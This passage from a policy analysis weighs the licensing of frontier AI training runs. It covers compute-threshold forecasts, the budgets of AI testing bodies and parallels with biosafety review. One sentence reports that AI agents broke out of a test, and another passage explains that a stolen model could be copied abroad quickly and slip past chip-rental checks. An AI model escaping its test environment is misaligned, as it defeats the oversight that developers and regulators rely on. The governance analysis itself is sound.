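*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counted 33 in mid-2025, so the estimate implies 20 to 78 new models a year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. If he is right, the upper end of the estimate looks more likely.

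These figures are worldwide. American companies made 26 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If that share held, an American board with a threshold of 10^26 would have received about 16 applications in 2026 and would receive about 54 a year from 2027 to 2029. With a threshold of 10^25, it would receive roughly 16 to 61 a year. The lower threshold does not always seem to produce more applications because the two forecasts use different methods.

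The number of applications could be higher than Epoch AI's count of models. Epoch AI leaves out models that companies never reveal, and it counts several models trained from the same base as one. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A board that required permission for each major round of later training would receive an application for each. It would also receive applications for training runs that later failed.

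Outside estimates could not replace the company's own records, either. When Epoch AI tested its method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator using that method could easily mistake a run of 6 × 10^25 for one above 10^26.

### Present staff and budgets

The two national testing bodies most often suggested for this work are small. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

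| Body | Staff | Money | Can it refuse a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | No published total found | $10 million a year | No |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About 100 or more | Roughly $80 million a year, from the ABC News comparison | No |
| AI Office, European Union | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | Not compared | It can order corrective measures |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, United States | About 2,800 in 2024 | About $940 million in 2024 | Yes |

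The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget for the 2026 fiscal year higher, at about $15 million, because it includes a temporary loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year for the testing, monitoring and standards work that the administration has already given it, not counting licensing. The administration has asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). That would pay for little more than a minimal version of the centre, which the Institute for Progress estimates would cost $26 million.

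Training reviews could quickly use up these budgets. As a rough estimate, if each application occupied five reviewers for 60 working days and a reviewer worked 220 days a year, 16 applications would need about 22 reviewers and 54 would need about 74. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so CAISI's $10 million would pay for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computers or management. That would be just enough to review the plans for 2026 if CAISI stopped testing models.

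Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's scientists can test a finished model quickly, and published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it. But The New York Times also reports that they do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. A board that approved training would need that information.

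The European AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is far larger than any of these bodies, though the comparison is loose. In 2024 it oversaw 94 power reactors, many of which it had regulated for decades, as well as hospitals and companies that use radioactive materials. An AI board would inspect fewer sites but would have to learn about a new kind of model every few months. The commission also recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, which would suit AI better than annual appropriations. At the chip price assumed earlier, the hypothetical training run would cost roughly $420 million, so a $1 million fee would add about 0.2%.

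More money alone would not solve the recruitment problem. Most staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. If such a body refused a company permission, the company could reasonably ask who had made the decision.

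### Three degrees of biological borrowing

Most of the American bills borrow nothing from the review of biological research. In the other countries' bills and non-legislative proposals, the borrowing ranges from a sentence to a whole system of committees.

Some proposals mention a biological precedent only in passing, without basing any of their design on it. Belfield does this in a sentence about high-risk experiments, and Anderljung and colleagues do it when they mention the select agent programme.

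Grinbaum and Adomaitis's list of worrying experiments, Stanford's review of AI grants and some companies' AI safety levels each borrow one procedure from a biological precedent. None of them gives an outside body authority over a privately funded training run.

Only Jordan's design and China's ethics system copy an earlier institution. No government has adopted Jordan's design, and China's system comes mainly from medical ethics.

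No proposal appears to have copied the closest American precedent, the select agent programme's approval of particular experiments. An AI version would combine a developer licence with separate approval for a short list of activities, such as large hacking tests or training runs far beyond those of any earlier model.

### Where the comparison with biology fits

The select agent programme oversees a little over 200 registered organisations. An AI inspectorate would have far fewer companies to oversee, so it could know each one much better. Twelve companies made all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about testing in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. She argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators might be faster and more independent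 than a new market of private assessors.

In both biology and AI, the work itself can cause harm before anyone publishes or sells the result. A researcher can become infected during an experiment, and AI agents can break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Biological reviews that depend on grants are a weaker precedent for AI training that is privately funded, and the hypothetical training run would cost about 40 times CAISI's annual budget. This is a reason to copy the select agent statute instead, which does not depend on grants.

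A harder problem is deciding what to put on the list. CSIS found that all the American state bills it compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most add loss of control. The bills show considerable agreement about harms, but an inspector could not use that agreement to identify which models can cause them. A laboratory can identify Ebola by sequencing the virus, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A board could start by listing types of experiment, which researchers can usually recognise in a plan, and leave the more uncertain judgements about capability to expert review.

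Copying also makes the comparison with biology less exact. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills about two terabytes. A thief could send it abroad in 27 minutes over a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second, and would not need to grow it or keep it alive. Viruses also multiply, and can spread without anyone's help once released, whereas a stolen model does nothing until someone runs it. But holding this model in memory would take only about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so checks on customers who rent chips in bulk would probably miss a thief running a single copy.
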